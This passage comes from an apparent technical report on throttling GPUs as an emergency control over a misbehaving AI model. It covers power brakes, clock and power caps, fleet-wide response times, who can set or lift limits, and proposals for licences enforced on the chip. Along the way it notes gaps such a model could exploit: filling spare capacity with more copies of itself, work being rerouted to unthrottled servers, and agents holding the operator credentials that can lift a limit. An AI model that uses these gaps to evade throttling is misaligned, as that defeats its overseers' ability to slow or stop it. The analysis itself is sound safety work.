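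On the A100s in Microsoft's study, the brake set the clock to 288 megahertz. Patel and colleagues write that it brings the GPU "down to almost a halt" and stops all progress. The effect seems milder judging by the clock, which is still about a fifth of the A100's normal 1.4 gigahertz. It isn't the chip's lowest setting either, since Liu and colleagues ran theirs at 210 megahertz. A chip at a fifth of its clock can still do about a fifth of its usual arithmetic, and decode might slow less than that. If the step in the worked example ran on an A100, with 4 milliseconds of arithmetic at 1,410 megahertz, the arithmetic would take about 20 milliseconds under the brake, and the model would still generate text at half speed.

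Patel and colleagues' characterisation tests covered clocks from 1.1 to 1.4 gigahertz, far above the brake's clock speed, so they don't show how much progress remains under the brake. The description may reflect the position of a cloud company whose customers expect quick replies. A service running near capacity that loses four-fifths of its computing speed can soon build up a queue it cannot clear. To its users it would seem to have stopped, although the chips were running as fast as their clocks allowed.

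### The brake on current chips

NVIDIA currently specifies only that the brake cuts core clocks by a factor of two or more, which on an H200 would mean 990 megahertz or lower. Within that range, the decode step in the worked example loses no speed at 990 megahertz but loses half its speed at a fifth of the top clock.

The brake operates on newer data-centre chips. Dell's *PowerEdge* support article, last revised in 2025, describes H100 servers that performed poorly because the brake was active when it should not have been. Updating the server firmware fixed the problem, and each GPU then drew about 700 watts in a stress test.

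Published clock figures come mostly from other kinds of hardware. Graphcore's C600 card drops from 1,500 to 550 megahertz, 37 per cent of its normal clock, and a typical application's power falls from 185 watts to less than 100. On NVIDIA's developer forum, the thread *RTX A5000 stuck at 400-500MHz due to HW Power Brake Slowdown* describes a workstation card that stayed below 500 megahertz while running computing jobs and graphics tests. Its owner had a 1,600-watt power supply, and the card never reached its 230-watt limit. A reply blamed the motherboard. Another thread, *300MHz GPU frequency limit for RTX A4000 on Linux*, is about a similar card held at 300 megahertz.

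These are individual complaints about faults, and workstation cards may behave differently from data-centre chips. They agree with the A100 figure in that the braked chips slowed severely but kept running. A reply in the A4000 thread said the same signal had no effect under the Windows driver. This is weak evidence, but if it is right, the brake's effect can depend on the driver as well as the wiring. An operator who wanted to use the brake against a misbehaving model would have to test it beforehand on the same chips and with the same kind of work.

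### Where throttling ends and shutdown begins

The power brake is a form of throttling because the chip keeps computing, even at 288 megahertz. The model stays in memory, and the chip can return to full speed when the signal ends. Reddy and colleagues describe two further steps. An operator can leave a server idle, so that it does no work but can resume at once, though it still draws about 30 per cent of its power. Or the operator can shut it down, which saves that power too, but the server then takes minutes to restart.

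For the people who use a service, the boundary is less clear. A service might be able to produce 1,000 tokens a second and receive requests for 800. If a throttle halves its capacity, the backlog grows by 300 tokens every second and reaches 180,000 after ten minutes. Waiting times keep growing until users give up or the operator turns some away. A single agent on an identical chip, with no queue and plenty of slack in its decode, might lose little or no speed. The same setting could therefore amount to a partial shutdown for customers while only slightly delaying the agent that caused the alarm.

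Clock limits also have a floor. The lowest supported clock is slower than the highest by a factor of 6.7 on an A100, 5.7 on an H200 and 3.4 on an MI250X, and only purely compute-bound work would slow by that much. An operator who needs a tenfold slowdown can't get it from the clock and has to stop some of the machines or pause the job part of the time.

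## How fast a throttle spreads across a fleet, and what it can single out

A clock limit can slow one chip within milliseconds. In an emergency, an operator would first have to notice the problem and decide to act, and then reach every chip in its fleet, perhaps tens of thousands of them. The time until the throttle works is the sum of four delays:

$$T = T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{decision}} + T_{\text{command}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

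The last term is the time a chip needs to settle at its new speed once the command has arrived.

In *GridPilot*, Constantinescu and Atienza (2026) timed a chain of this kind on a machine with three V100s, an older NVIDIA GPU. Their system cuts a cluster's power when the electricity grid suddenly loses supply. They report that the grid's message takes about 1 millisecond to arrive, and a small program then looks up the new power cap in a prepared table in less than 0.05 milliseconds. Sending the cap through the driver takes about 5 milliseconds, and the chips settle about 90 milliseconds later. Over 90 trials, the whole chain took a median of 97 milliseconds and at most about 101.

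No step in that chain requires judgement, because the message signals the problem and the table sets the response. When an AI system may be misbehaving, a monitor has to flag the suspicious activity and people usually have to interpret it, and both steps can take far longer than anything the chips do.

### Microsoft's delays in 2023

Patel and colleagues report on a larger installation, a row of 40 servers with eight A100s each. Power readings for the row arrived 2 seconds late. Out-of-band commands, which go through a server's management controller instead of the driver, took up to 40 seconds to cap power or limit clocks, compared with 5 seconds for the power brake.

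*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), the later version of the study, adds that the 40-second delay applies even to a single server. In-band changes, made through the driver, take a few milliseconds. But a cloud company that rents out GPUs usually hands the driver to the customer's virtual machine, so it has to use the slow route. An AI laboratory that manages its own servers can make changes through the driver.

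Out-of-band commands also sometimes fail without reporting an error, so an operator would have to read the settings back and repeat any commands that failed, which could double the delay. The commands must go out in parallel. A site with 12,000 GPUs has about 1,500 eight-GPU servers, and a controller that waited 40 seconds for each server in turn would need almost 17 hours.

Patel and colleagues designed a staged policy around these delays. When one of a data centre's backup power units fails, the others can carry the worst-case overload for only 10 seconds. Noticing the overload takes 3 to 5 seconds and the brake another 5, so the brake can just meet the deadline, while an ordinary out-of-band command comes too late. The gentler steps have to begin well before the row reaches its limit:

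| Power draw of the row, as a share of its budget | Low-priority servers | High-priority servers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 80 per cent | No limit | No limit |
| Above 80 per cent | 1,275 MHz | No limit |
| Above 89 per cent | 1,110 MHz | 1,305 MHz, if slowing the others is not enough |
| Above 100 per cent | Power brake, 288 MHz | Power brake, 288 MHz |

In the inference cluster studied, power could jump by almost 12 per cent of the budget within 40 seconds. The second threshold is therefore set at 89 per cent, which should give a command time to take effect before the row overloads. The system lifts the limits once power has fallen 5 per cent below the threshold, a margin that stops it from repeatedly switching them on and off. In a simulation using six weeks of production power data, the policy let a row hold 30 per cent more servers, and low-priority work lost less than 2 per cent of its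 throughput.

As it stands, the policy would do little against a dangerous model. It is triggered by power draw, and a misbehaving model need not draw more power than a well-behaved one. Its limits, except for the brake, are also too mild to slow decode much. An operator could keep the stages but tie them to how serious the evidence of misbehaviour is. Deciding in advance what each stage does would save time later.

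### NVIDIA's software for whole sites

NVIDIA's Dynamic Power Software extends this kind of control from a row to a whole site. NVIDIA says the software holds a map of the site's electrical network, from the utility connection down to individual GPUs. It collects power readings, moves unused power allowance to chips that can use it and checks each group of machines against its budget. According to *Redfish API*, a page of NVIDIA's documentation for the software, the software sets power limits out-of-band, through the management controllers of servers from the H100 generation onwards.

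The software is still a developer preview, and NVIDIA tells customers not to use it in production except as part of an authorised collaboration. NVIDIA suggests that new users start with a four-rack pilot. The software responds to power events and to emergencies such as electricity shortages on a "best-effort" basis.

An outside signal can already set the power limit for a site. NVIDIA's *Managing Power Constraints* explains that a company that manages grid contracts can send the software a target in megawatts, with start and end times, for some or all of the site's power feeds. The software then lowers the power of participating jobs. It never ends a running job, so it may miss a target that can't be met without ending one.

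Two of its rules could cause trouble in an AI emergency. If targets overlap, the most recently scheduled one takes precedence. For example, if a site has a ceiling of 6 megawatts from 4 to 7 p.m. and a later instruction sets 8 megawatts from 5 to 6, the ceiling rises to 8 for that hour. A routine instruction from the grid could accidentally loosen an emergency throttle in the same way. Power also returns automatically when a target expires, so the operator would have to choose a distant end time or keep renewing the limit.

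Calculating the power limits for a large site takes very little time. *nvPAX* (Sivan, Shabat and Shkolnisky, 2026) describes an NVIDIA program that divides a power budget among devices without exceeding the capacity of any rack, hall or feed. In a simulation using three days of power readings from a data centre with more than 12,000 H100s, each calculation took an average of 265 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, not counting the time needed to collect the readings or apply the limits. In the paper's example, a site collects readings, calculates limits and applies them every 30 seconds, so an order that arrived just after one cycle began could wait almost 30 seconds for the next.

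An emergency order that gives every chip the same low limit could skip both the calculation and the wait. There would be nothing to optimise, and a prepared value like those in GridPilot's table would be enough.

Unlike an emergency throttle, the allocator distributes as much of the available power as it can, so an operator who wanted to slow the site would have to lower the power budget or each chip's maximum. The allocator also treats any minimum power that a tenant's contract guarantees as a hard constraint. If the suspicious model belonged to a tenant with such a guarantee, the allocator could not cut that tenant's power below the minimum until someone changed the constraint.

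### A trial in London

*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, describes a five-day trial in December 2025 in which a working GPU cluster cut its power in response to outside requests. The cluster, at a London data centre of the cloud company Nebius, had 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs and drew about 130 kilowatts. National Grid, which runs the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, sent 22 requests through an online portal, some without warning.

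One surprise request simulated the sudden loss of two power plants in 2019, and the cluster cut its power by 30 per cent within 40 seconds. In another test it cut its power by 40 per cent in about a minute. Emerald AI's control software acted without human intervention and met all of the more than 200 power targets in the requests. It did not know in advance which jobs would start or finish.

The trial shows that an outside message can lower power on recent chips in under a minute, but it doesn't show that the models ran more slowly. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, explain that the software both capped GPU power and paused low-priority jobs. Pausing a job reduces the cluster's power without slowing the others. During a ten-hour reduction, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8 per cent of their normal performance. That is a success for a grid service,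 but an emergency throttle could easily fail to slow the dangerous model if it left the most important ones at almost full speed.

The cluster was also small, and the partners had an interest in a good result, since Emerald AI sells the software. A site with 100 times as many GPUs might respond as quickly if its servers received commands in parallel, but the trial did not test that.

### Timelines for a site, a company and an industry

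The table adds up the four delays for three emergencies of increasing size. The machine delays are cautious figures from Microsoft and NVIDIA, and the human delays are guesses chosen to be plausible.

| Step | One site | One company | Many companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor raises the alarm | 1 minute | 1 minute | 1 minute | Assumed |
| People decide to throttle | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | Assumed |
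| The decision reaches other sites or companies | None | 15 minutes | 6 hours | Assumed |
| Wait for the next control cycle | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | Assumed, from NVIDIA's example |
| Calculation of the limits | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 0.3 seconds | Measured in simulation |
| Command and chip response | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | Measured on A100 servers |
| Total | about 12 minutes | about 47 minutes | about 6.5 hours | |

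The last three steps take about 70 seconds in every column, assuming all sites act in parallel and every command works the first time. That is about a tenth of the total for one site, 2.5 per cent for one company and 0.3 per cent for many companies. If the chips took ten times as long to respond, the total for one company would rise from 47 minutes to 53. If its staff decided in 5 minutes instead of 30, the total would fall to 22.

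The estimate of 30 minutes for a company matches the limit in OpenAI's procedure. The 15 minutes for passing on the decision may be too short, because engineers normally try a risky change at one site before they extend it to the rest. Changing ten sites in sequence, with a ten-minute check after each, would take 100 minutes. The technology for company-wide throttling already exists, however. Sivan and colleagues cite Dynamo, which coordinated power capping across Facebook's entire fleet and slowed lower-priority work first.

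The six-hour figure for many companies is the least certain in the table. Each company would have to receive the warning, judge whether to believe it and accept a loss of revenue that its competitors might not. The closest thing to a shared channel is being built for the electricity grid. *Emerald AI, Google and NVIDIA Launch Alliance* (Parker, 2026) announced a coalition of companies whose data centres would adjust their power use to grid conditions. A few months earlier, *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* (Trabish, 2026) reported that data-centre companies and utilities were still looking for common operating guidelines.

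Even a finished grid channel would be an unreliable way to slow AI. Parker notes that a data centre can also draw less power from the grid by discharging batteries or running its own generators. It would then fully meet the request while every model ran at normal speed.

Letting the alarm trigger the throttle, and having people decide afterwards whether to keep it, would save the most time. Suppose a monitor's alarm halves the speed of a suspicious agent after the 70 seconds of machine delay, and staff take 30 minutes to investigate. The agent does about 15.6 minutes' worth of its normal work in that time. If the throttle waited for the staff's verdict, the agent would do the full 30 minutes' worth. Few operators would let a monitor shut down a whole site by itself, but a throttle is easier to automate because a false alarm does less harm.

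Automation also removes a check, so a faulty monitor, or someone who deliberately triggered the monitor, could slow a large service within a minute. The monitor's error rate and the number of chips one alarm can affect would then matter more than the speed of the commands.

### Chips, not models

A throttle acts on chips, so to slow one model, the operator has to know which chips are running it. An AI laboratory that schedules its own jobs can look this up, but a cloud company often can't. Patel and colleagues point out in the 2024 study that a customer who brings a model in a virtual machine hides it from the provider. Even when a cloud company offers the model itself, its infrastructure teams tend to treat the virtual machines as black boxes. Sivan and colleagues suggest that a provider without access to a tenant's job list can infer from power draw whether a chip is busy, but that doesn't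 reveal what the chip is running.

Without that knowledge, the operator has to throttle in larger units, such as a tenant's whole allocation, a row of racks or everything on one power feed. NVIDIA's interface for outside signals, for example, accepts targets for each feed. The racks wired to a feed may run several tenants' models and only part of the suspicious model.

Priority classes allow a finer choice of which jobs to slow. The London software read each job's priority from the cluster's scheduler, and nvPAX can give power to one priority level after another. Today these classes reflect commercial importance, which could be the wrong order in an emergency, because a company's most capable model, serving its best customers, would probably have the highest priority and slow down last. An operator would need a separate list that ranks jobs by how dangerous they might be, and would have to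 update it as models move between servers. Dynamic Power Software already lets operators put machines into groups with their own budgets and policies, so operators could apply such a list with existing tools.

An operator can also throttle a single phase of inference if prefill and decode run on separate groups of GPUs, as in the system of Kim and colleagues, because each group can have its own limit. Limiting only the decode group would slow an agent's writing but not its prompt reading. On GPUs that handle both phases, one limit affects both.

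The same system shows how energy-saving software could undo a throttle. It includes a guard that measures how long users wait for tokens and relaxes the limit if the wait becomes too long. The guard never activated in the tests, but if an operator used such a system for an emergency throttle and left the guard on, it would lift the limit as soon as the throttle noticeably delayed the output.

Training needs much less precision, because the chips in a large run wait for one another at every step. Roughly,

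$$T_{\text{step}} = \max_i\left(T_{\text{compute},\,i}\right) + T_{\text{communication}}$$

where $i$ runs over all the chips in the job. Suppose that a job spends 80 per cent of each step computing and 20 per cent exchanging results, and that an operator halves the computing speed of a single chip. The step now takes 2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 times as long, so the whole run falls to 56 per cent of its normal speed, whether it uses 100 chips or 10,000. Sivan and colleagues treat this as a problem to avoid and spread power shortages evenly within each priority class for that reason.

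In an emergency, a throttle can therefore slow a training run even if most of the commands fail. The people in charge of the run could restart from a saved checkpoint without the slow server, so throttling one chip works only if they cooperate or until they find the cause. An operator who throttles a rack because of a suspicious agent there may also accidentally slow a huge training run that uses a few chips in the same rack.

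With inference, by contrast, separate copies of a model don't wait for one another, so each server that misses the command keeps producing output at full speed. If 1 per cent of a site's 1,500 servers failed to respond, 15 servers with 120 GPUs would remain unthrottled, which is enough to run many copies of an agent.

### How spare capacity weakens a throttle

A service that isn't running at full capacity can lose some speed without losing any output. Let $u$ be its utilisation, meaning its current output as a share of the most it could produce at full speed. Let $s$ be the speed of the throttled fleet as a share of its normal maximum. Before the throttle, the fleet produces $u$. Afterwards it still produces $u$ if it can, but never more than $s$. The fraction of output lost is therefore

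$$\text{loss} = 1 - \frac{\min(u, s)}{u} = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{s}{u}\right)$$

Output falls only if the throttled speed $s$, as a fraction of full speed, is below the utilisation $u$. At 70 per cent utilisation, a throttle to half speed reduces output by 1 − 0.5/0.7, or 29 per cent, while a throttle to three-quarters speed does not reduce it.

| Utilisation | Loss at three-quarters speed | Loss at half speed | Loss at quarter speed |
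|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 0 | 29 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 17 per cent | 44 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 25 per cent | 50 per cent | 75 per cent |

The formula assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, that any free chip can take any request, and that every chip slows by the same factor. That factor has to measure how much the model slows, not how much the clock does, since halving the clock may leave decode speed almost unchanged. Power readings do not give the value of $u$. Patel and colleagues report that an inference cluster peaked at 79 per cent of its power budget, but that is not its utilisation in this sense.

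Demand from a misbehaving AI might not stay the same. If it could start more copies of itself whenever chips were free, it would fill the spare capacity before the throttle, and the bottom row of the table would apply. If it started them only after the throttle, it could use the spare capacity to make up for each copy's lost speed. An operator would have to limit the number of copies as well as throttle the chips. The bottom row also applies to a training run that keeps its chips constantly busy.

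Spare capacity can maintain a throttled service's total output, but it doesn't stop individual agents from slowing down. If a service at 70 per cent utilisation is throttled to three-quarters speed, it still answers as many requests per hour, but an agent that spends all its time generating text takes a third longer to finish a task. A moderate throttle therefore causes the operator fairly little disruption. Even if a false alarm halved this service's speed for 30 minutes, the operator would lose less than 9 minutes' worth of normal output.

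If the throttle covers only a share $q$ of the fleet, total capacity falls to $1 - q(1 - s)$, and output drops only if that capacity is below $u$. With $u$ at 0.7 and $s$ at 0.5, the operator has to throttle more than 60 per cent of the chips before output falls. Up to that share, the unthrottled chips can take on the displaced work.

Williams and colleagues saw such a shift in a test with two clusters of 80 H100s each, one in Virginia and one in Chicago. They capped the Virginia GPUs at 375 watts and took some of them out of service. When replies slowed, the software that distributed the requests moved about a tenth of the test traffic to Chicago. Another program brought more GPUs into use there, and users would hardly have noticed the change. To slow a model that runs in several places, an operator would have to throttle it in all of them or stop the software from moving the work.

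The same arithmetic applies between companies. Suppose three companies of equal size each run at 70 per cent utilisation, and their customers can switch freely. If one throttles its whole fleet to half speed, the three together still have 83 per cent of their original capacity, which is more than the 70 per cent in use, so total output need not fall. A throttle by one company can contain a model that only that company runs, but it would do little about a model whose weights were already on the other companies' chips.

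## Who can set and undo limits on chips in use today

A power cap or clock limit restricts only people who lack permission to change it. On an ordinary NVIDIA server, control over these limits has five layers, from the programs that use the accelerator to the company that made it.

| Layer | Can set | Can override | Can only observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program without administrator rights | Nothing directly | Nothing | Clock, power draw and current limits |
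| Tenant with administrator rights | Power caps and clock limits, through the driver | Its own earlier settings | Lower limits set by the operator |
| Operator, through the management controller | Power caps, clock limits, the power brake, and whether the server is on | Any looser limit set by the tenant | The power budget that the server's power supplies allow |
| The building's power equipment | The supply of power, and in some servers the power brake | Any software setting, by braking the chips or cutting them off | Total power draw |
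| Manufacturer, through signed firmware | The range within which everyone else can set limits | Any setting outside that range | Whatever the operator reports |

### Control from inside the machine

In-band control goes through the driver, the software that lets an operating system use its GPU. When an administrator uses the nvidia-smi tool to hold a GPU at 600 megahertz, the tool sends the request to NVIDIA's management library, which passes it to the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's privileged core. The driver then sends the setting to the chip's firmware, which adjusts the clock.

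NVIDIA requires root rights (full administrator rights on Linux) to set a power cap or clock limit with this tool, or to restore the default clocks. Programs can read the settings without special rights, so it is hard to stop them from detecting a throttle.

Administrators can't always share these rights. In *Using NVML API on HPC cluster without root access*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user of a shared cluster describes a script meant to let ordinary users change GPU settings until the next restart. The script failed with a "Not Supported" error even when run with administrator rights. Ordinary users can still influence the settings indirectly on some clusters. *Datacenter Energy Optimized Power Profiles* gives an example in which a user requests an energy-saving profile in the command that submits a training job.

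In-band limits may not last. On modules that combine a GPU with a CPU, the power limit returns to its default when the driver unloads, such as when the machine restarts.

### Control through the management controller

Out-of-band control bypasses the driver and the operating system. It uses the management controller, which has its own network connection. On NVIDIA's servers, the controller accepts commands in Redfish, an industry standard for managing hardware over a network. NVIDIA's documentation for DPS, its power-management software for whole sites, and NVIDIA's *Managing Power Capping* together show how a new power cap reaches a GPU in a B200 machine:

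1. The operator's software sends a username and password to the management controller, which returns a token for later requests.
2. The software reads the range of caps that the GPU accepts, which is 200 to 1,000 watts in NVIDIA's example.
3. It sends a new cap for that GPU. The controller rejects any value outside the range, such as 50 watts.
4. The controller passes the cap to the GPU over a separate hardware channel.
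5. The GPU's power-management unit compares the cap with any others and applies the lowest.

Operators can also set power limits for a server's processors and memory, and turn power profiles on or off. On B200 servers, DPS can cap each GPU separately, but on H100 and H200 servers it sets one limit for all the GPUs together, such as 5,600 watts for eight. A tenant who rented two of the eight would share that limit with whoever used the other six.

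The software's list of commands doesn't include a clock limit, which is a drawback in an emergency because power caps often fail to slow decode. Patel and colleagues could set clock limits out-of-band on Microsoft's A100s, so the hardware channel allowed it. An operator who wants to do this on newer machines would have to check in advance that its tools support it.

Some servers restrict access even to the power cap. According to *GET*, a page of Lenovo's server documentation, the management controller hides a GPU's power limit unless the owner has installed a particular licence.

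An administrator account on the management controller can control much more than power. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support*, part of the guide to its DGX B300 server, includes commands for changing passwords, installing firmware, choosing which system the server starts from and switching the server off immediately, so anyone who can throttle such a server with this account can also shut it down. DPS takes the username and password from a store in the operator's cluster software, and anyone who obtained them from that store could change the limits.

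Operators can divide these powers among several accounts. OpenBMC, open-source software for management controllers, has three default roles. Administrator accounts can configure everything, operator accounts can configure components but can't manage other users, and read-only accounts can change only their own details. A monitoring program with a read-only account could check that a throttle was still in place but couldn't lift it.

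Root access to the main machine doesn't automatically include control of its management controller. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020) recommends making the controller's settings read-only or inaccessible from the machine, to protect them from users with elevated rights. NVIDIA is less strict on the B300, where an administrator can open an internal network link from the machine to the controller but needs the controller's username and password to give it commands.

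### When the tenant holds the driver

Cloud companies often give a tenant's virtual machine direct access to a physical GPU. This is called passthrough, and it gives the tenant nearly the chip's full speed. *MaLV-OS* (2025) describes it as the most widely used technique in public clouds, and *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) gives Google Cloud as an example. Patel, Gong and colleagues explain in *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs* that the cloud company's software loses control of the GPU completely when it assigns the chip to a virtual machine.

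The tenant can then set whatever in-band limits it likes. Microsoft has more control over its ordinary processors than over rented GPUs. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes in-band software that slows only the cores running less important virtual machines. If that doesn't reduce power enough, an out-of-band mechanism slows every core equally. On rented GPUs, Microsoft has to rely on out-of-band control from the start.

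Patel and colleagues therefore built their power-management system for Microsoft on out-of-band settings that take precedence over the tenant's. For power caps, NVIDIA's rule amounts to

$$C = \min\left(C_{\text{firmware}},\ C_{\text{in-band}},\ C_{\text{out-of-band}}\right)$$

where $C$ is the cap that the chip obeys. If the firmware allows 1,000 watts, the tenant asks for 700 and the operator sets 300, the chip gets 300. The tenant could lower the cap further, to 250 watts, but couldn't raise it above 300. By the same rule, an operator can't use a higher cap to speed up a chip that its tenant has chosen to slow.

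Operators can request power profiles out-of-band and tenants can request them in-band. If the requested profiles conflict, the driver applies a fixed priority order among them. With passthrough, that driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so a profile is probably a less secure way to restrain a tenant than a power cap, which the chip itself enforces.

Tenants are harder to throttle separately when they share a GPU. Patel, Gong and colleagues found that all partitions of an A100 run on the same clock, and that NVIDIA offered no way to set the power use of each virtual machine on a shared chip. An operator who slowed one of these tenants would therefore slow the others too.

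### Power equipment and firmware

On the B300, the server's power budget also depends on how many power supplies are active. Operators can read the rules for this through Redfish but cannot change them. One rule limits the whole server to 6,000 watts when only two supplies are working.

An operator could in principle throttle a B300 by cutting the power to its other supplies. If the eight GPUs received 70 per cent of the remaining power budget, the share in one of NVIDIA's example policies, each would have 525 watts, which is a fairly mild cap. The operator would first have to test whether the server would keep running after the change. But an administrator logged in to the server couldn't lift the cap, because restoring the supplies would require access to the building's power controls.

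The manufacturer's firmware defines the highest power cap a GPU can have. NVIDIA also lets users reach some low-level controls only through ready-made profiles, for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property. Other settings are open to operators but not to tenants. For example, nvidia-smi can display a power setting called the EDPp multiplier but can't change it, while one of NVIDIA's Redfish commands resets it.

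The firmware ceiling is the only limit in the table that operators can't ordinarily lift. NVIDIA sets it at the most power the chip can use, so it doesn't slow normal work. NVIDIA could publish an update with a lower ceiling, but operators choose when to install updates. The B300's management controller normally accepts only versions newer than the installed one, but an administrator can override that check and reinstall an older version.

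### Whom a limit binds

Tenants normally have no account on the management controller, so they can't lift a limit that the operator sets out of band. The operator can lift it as quickly as it was set. Lenovo's documentation page *PATCH* describes a single request that sets a GPU's power limit if it contains a number and disables the limit if the value is empty. NVIDIA's Redfish commands also include one that clears an out-of-band limit.

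An AI laboratory that rents GPUs from a cloud company is a tenant, and the cloud company can slow its models even if the laboratory objects. A laboratory that owns and runs its servers is an operator and can lift any limit that its own staff set. A tenant also has an operator's powers if it rents whole servers and receives administrator accounts on their management controllers.

One team in a company can also limit another. If an infrastructure team controls the management controllers and research teams have access only to the driver, the infrastructure team can set limits that the researchers cannot lift, as a cloud company can with its tenants. The company as a whole can still lift them.

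When Google rents out NVIDIA GPUs by passthrough, it is in much the same position as Microsoft. But Google also designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centres. Even a limit in TPU firmware would bind only Google's customers, because Google could write and sign a replacement. A limit could bind Google only if someone outside the company controlled which firmware the chips accept.

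How much it matters who can undo a limit depends on whether the operator wants the throttle. A willing operator already has what it needs to slow a tenant's model and keep it slow. The main danger is then a mistake by its own staff or software, such as a routine command that overwrites an emergency cap. Automatic power-management software would need to receive a signal about the emergency or have its permission to change the limit revoked.

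On servers that it uses itself, a willing operator could also guard against lifting a throttle too hastily by having one team set a cap through the driver and another set the same cap through the management controller. Since the lower cap takes effect, either team could slow the chip, but both would have to agree before it returned to full speed. The teams would not have equal control, however, because an administrator of the management controller could restart the server, which would unload the driver and might clear the other team's cap. The other team would probably notice, since a restart would interrupt the running model.

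These controls achieve very little against an unwilling operator. The operator could refuse to throttle, or set a limit while inspectors watched and remove it after they left. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because the clock and limit readings come from machines the operator controls. An electricity supplier can measure the site's total power, but the operator could reduce that by pausing unimportant jobs while its most capable model ran at full speed. The supplier could also cut the site off, but that would be meant to shut the chips down rather than throttle them, and it might not work because the site might have its own generators.

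An outsider could put legal or commercial pressure on an unwilling party or, if that party rents its chips from a cloud company, ask the company to throttle them. Otherwise, the throttle would have to be one the operator couldn't change, such as a limit built into the chip or into firmware that only someone else could sign.

If AI agents administer the servers and hold the operator's credentials, any limit that those credentials can lift doesn't bind the agents either.

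## Proposals for usage limits enforced on the chip

A limit can bind an operator only if it depends on something the operator doesn't hold, which in most proposals is a cryptographic key. A regulator or manufacturer uses the key to sign a permission that expires. The chip checks the signature and stops or slows down if it has no valid permission.

Such a permission is one kind of hardware-enabled mechanism. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use that term in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* for ways to advance AI policy goals through functions built into the hardware used to develop and run AI systems. That hardware can be an accelerator, a network card or a switch, and some mechanisms would need only a firmware update.

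### Mechanisms that report and mechanisms that restrict

Some mechanisms only report on a chip. In remote attestation, the chip uses its own secret key to sign a statement of what firmware or software it is running, and someone elsewhere checks the signature. A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. The owner can delay the answer but can't make the signal travel faster, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. According to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, such a check can typically show only which country a chip is in.

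Metering counts how much work a chip does. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) notes that H100s already have counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence when a chip's owner wants to cheat.

Reporting could let an outsider confirm that a throttle is in place, but it doesn't slow the chip. Mechanisms that restrict use limit the chip directly, usually through a licence. They often need reporting too, because an issuer may want proof of how an owner used the last licence before granting another.

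James Petrie wrote or co-wrote most of the designs below, so they are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

### Licences in a security module or in firmware

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed an early version of on-chip usage limits. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module, a protected component that checks whether the chip's firmware and software are valid and up to date. The module could also require an operating licence for that particular chip, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. If any check failed, the module would block the chip from operating.

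CNAS made its proposal with export controls in mind. For example, a regulator could withhold a licence from an owner who obtained a chip illegally or refused a legally required inspection of how it was used. An on/off control suits such cases, which may be why the early designers paid little attention to slowing chips down.

In the same year, Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, described an offline licence that a manufacturer could add through firmware. It would work as follows:

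1. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and that the firmware is not an outdated version.
2. It looks in its memory for an unused licence, a small file that contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and a number of clock cycles.
3. It checks that the identity number is its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, and that the regulator's signature is genuine.
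4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the clock cycles to its allowance.
5. As the chip runs, the allowance falls with each clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The licence is "offline" because the chip needs no connection to the regulator. The owner can receive licences by email and carry them to machines that have no internet connection.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. If the meter counted core clock cycles on an H200 at its top speed of 1,980 megahertz, the licence would last about 5.8 days. But the chip may not have enough permanent memory for licences that short. Petrie estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for recording used licences. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits would need licences lasting at least 18 days each to run for five years.

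To avoid this limit, the chip could generate a request containing random data each time it needs a licence, and the regulator could sign that request. An old signature would not match a new request, so the chip would not need a permanent record. But it would have to get a new signature whenever it restarted.

### Thousands of small off-switches

A firmware licence depends on a few checks in one place, and an attacker who defeats them gains full use of the chip. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes spreading thousands of independent "security blocks" across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right according to its address.

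A block's allowance is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number, the owner sends it to the issuer, and the issuer returns a signed licence that is valid only for that number. If the signature is genuine, the allowance rises. It then falls by one with each operation the block permits, and at zero the block stops its part of the chip. Each block stores only the issuer's public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so the chip holds no secret that would let a thief forge licences.

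To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or only 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

These designs rely on expiry because an owner could block an "off" signal by keeping the chip offline and shielding it from radio signals. Petrie and colleagues call a time-limited licence the only reliable remote off-switch, since the owner controls what information reaches the chip. The chip stops when its licence expires unless a renewal message arrives, so blocking messages doesn't help the owner.

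### Flexible guarantees and who may change the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let the rules change after a chip is sold. Petrie and colleagues described them in a three-part 2025 report. A flexHEG device puts the accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could require a licence for everything the accelerator does, or only for certain jobs, such as training runs above a set size.

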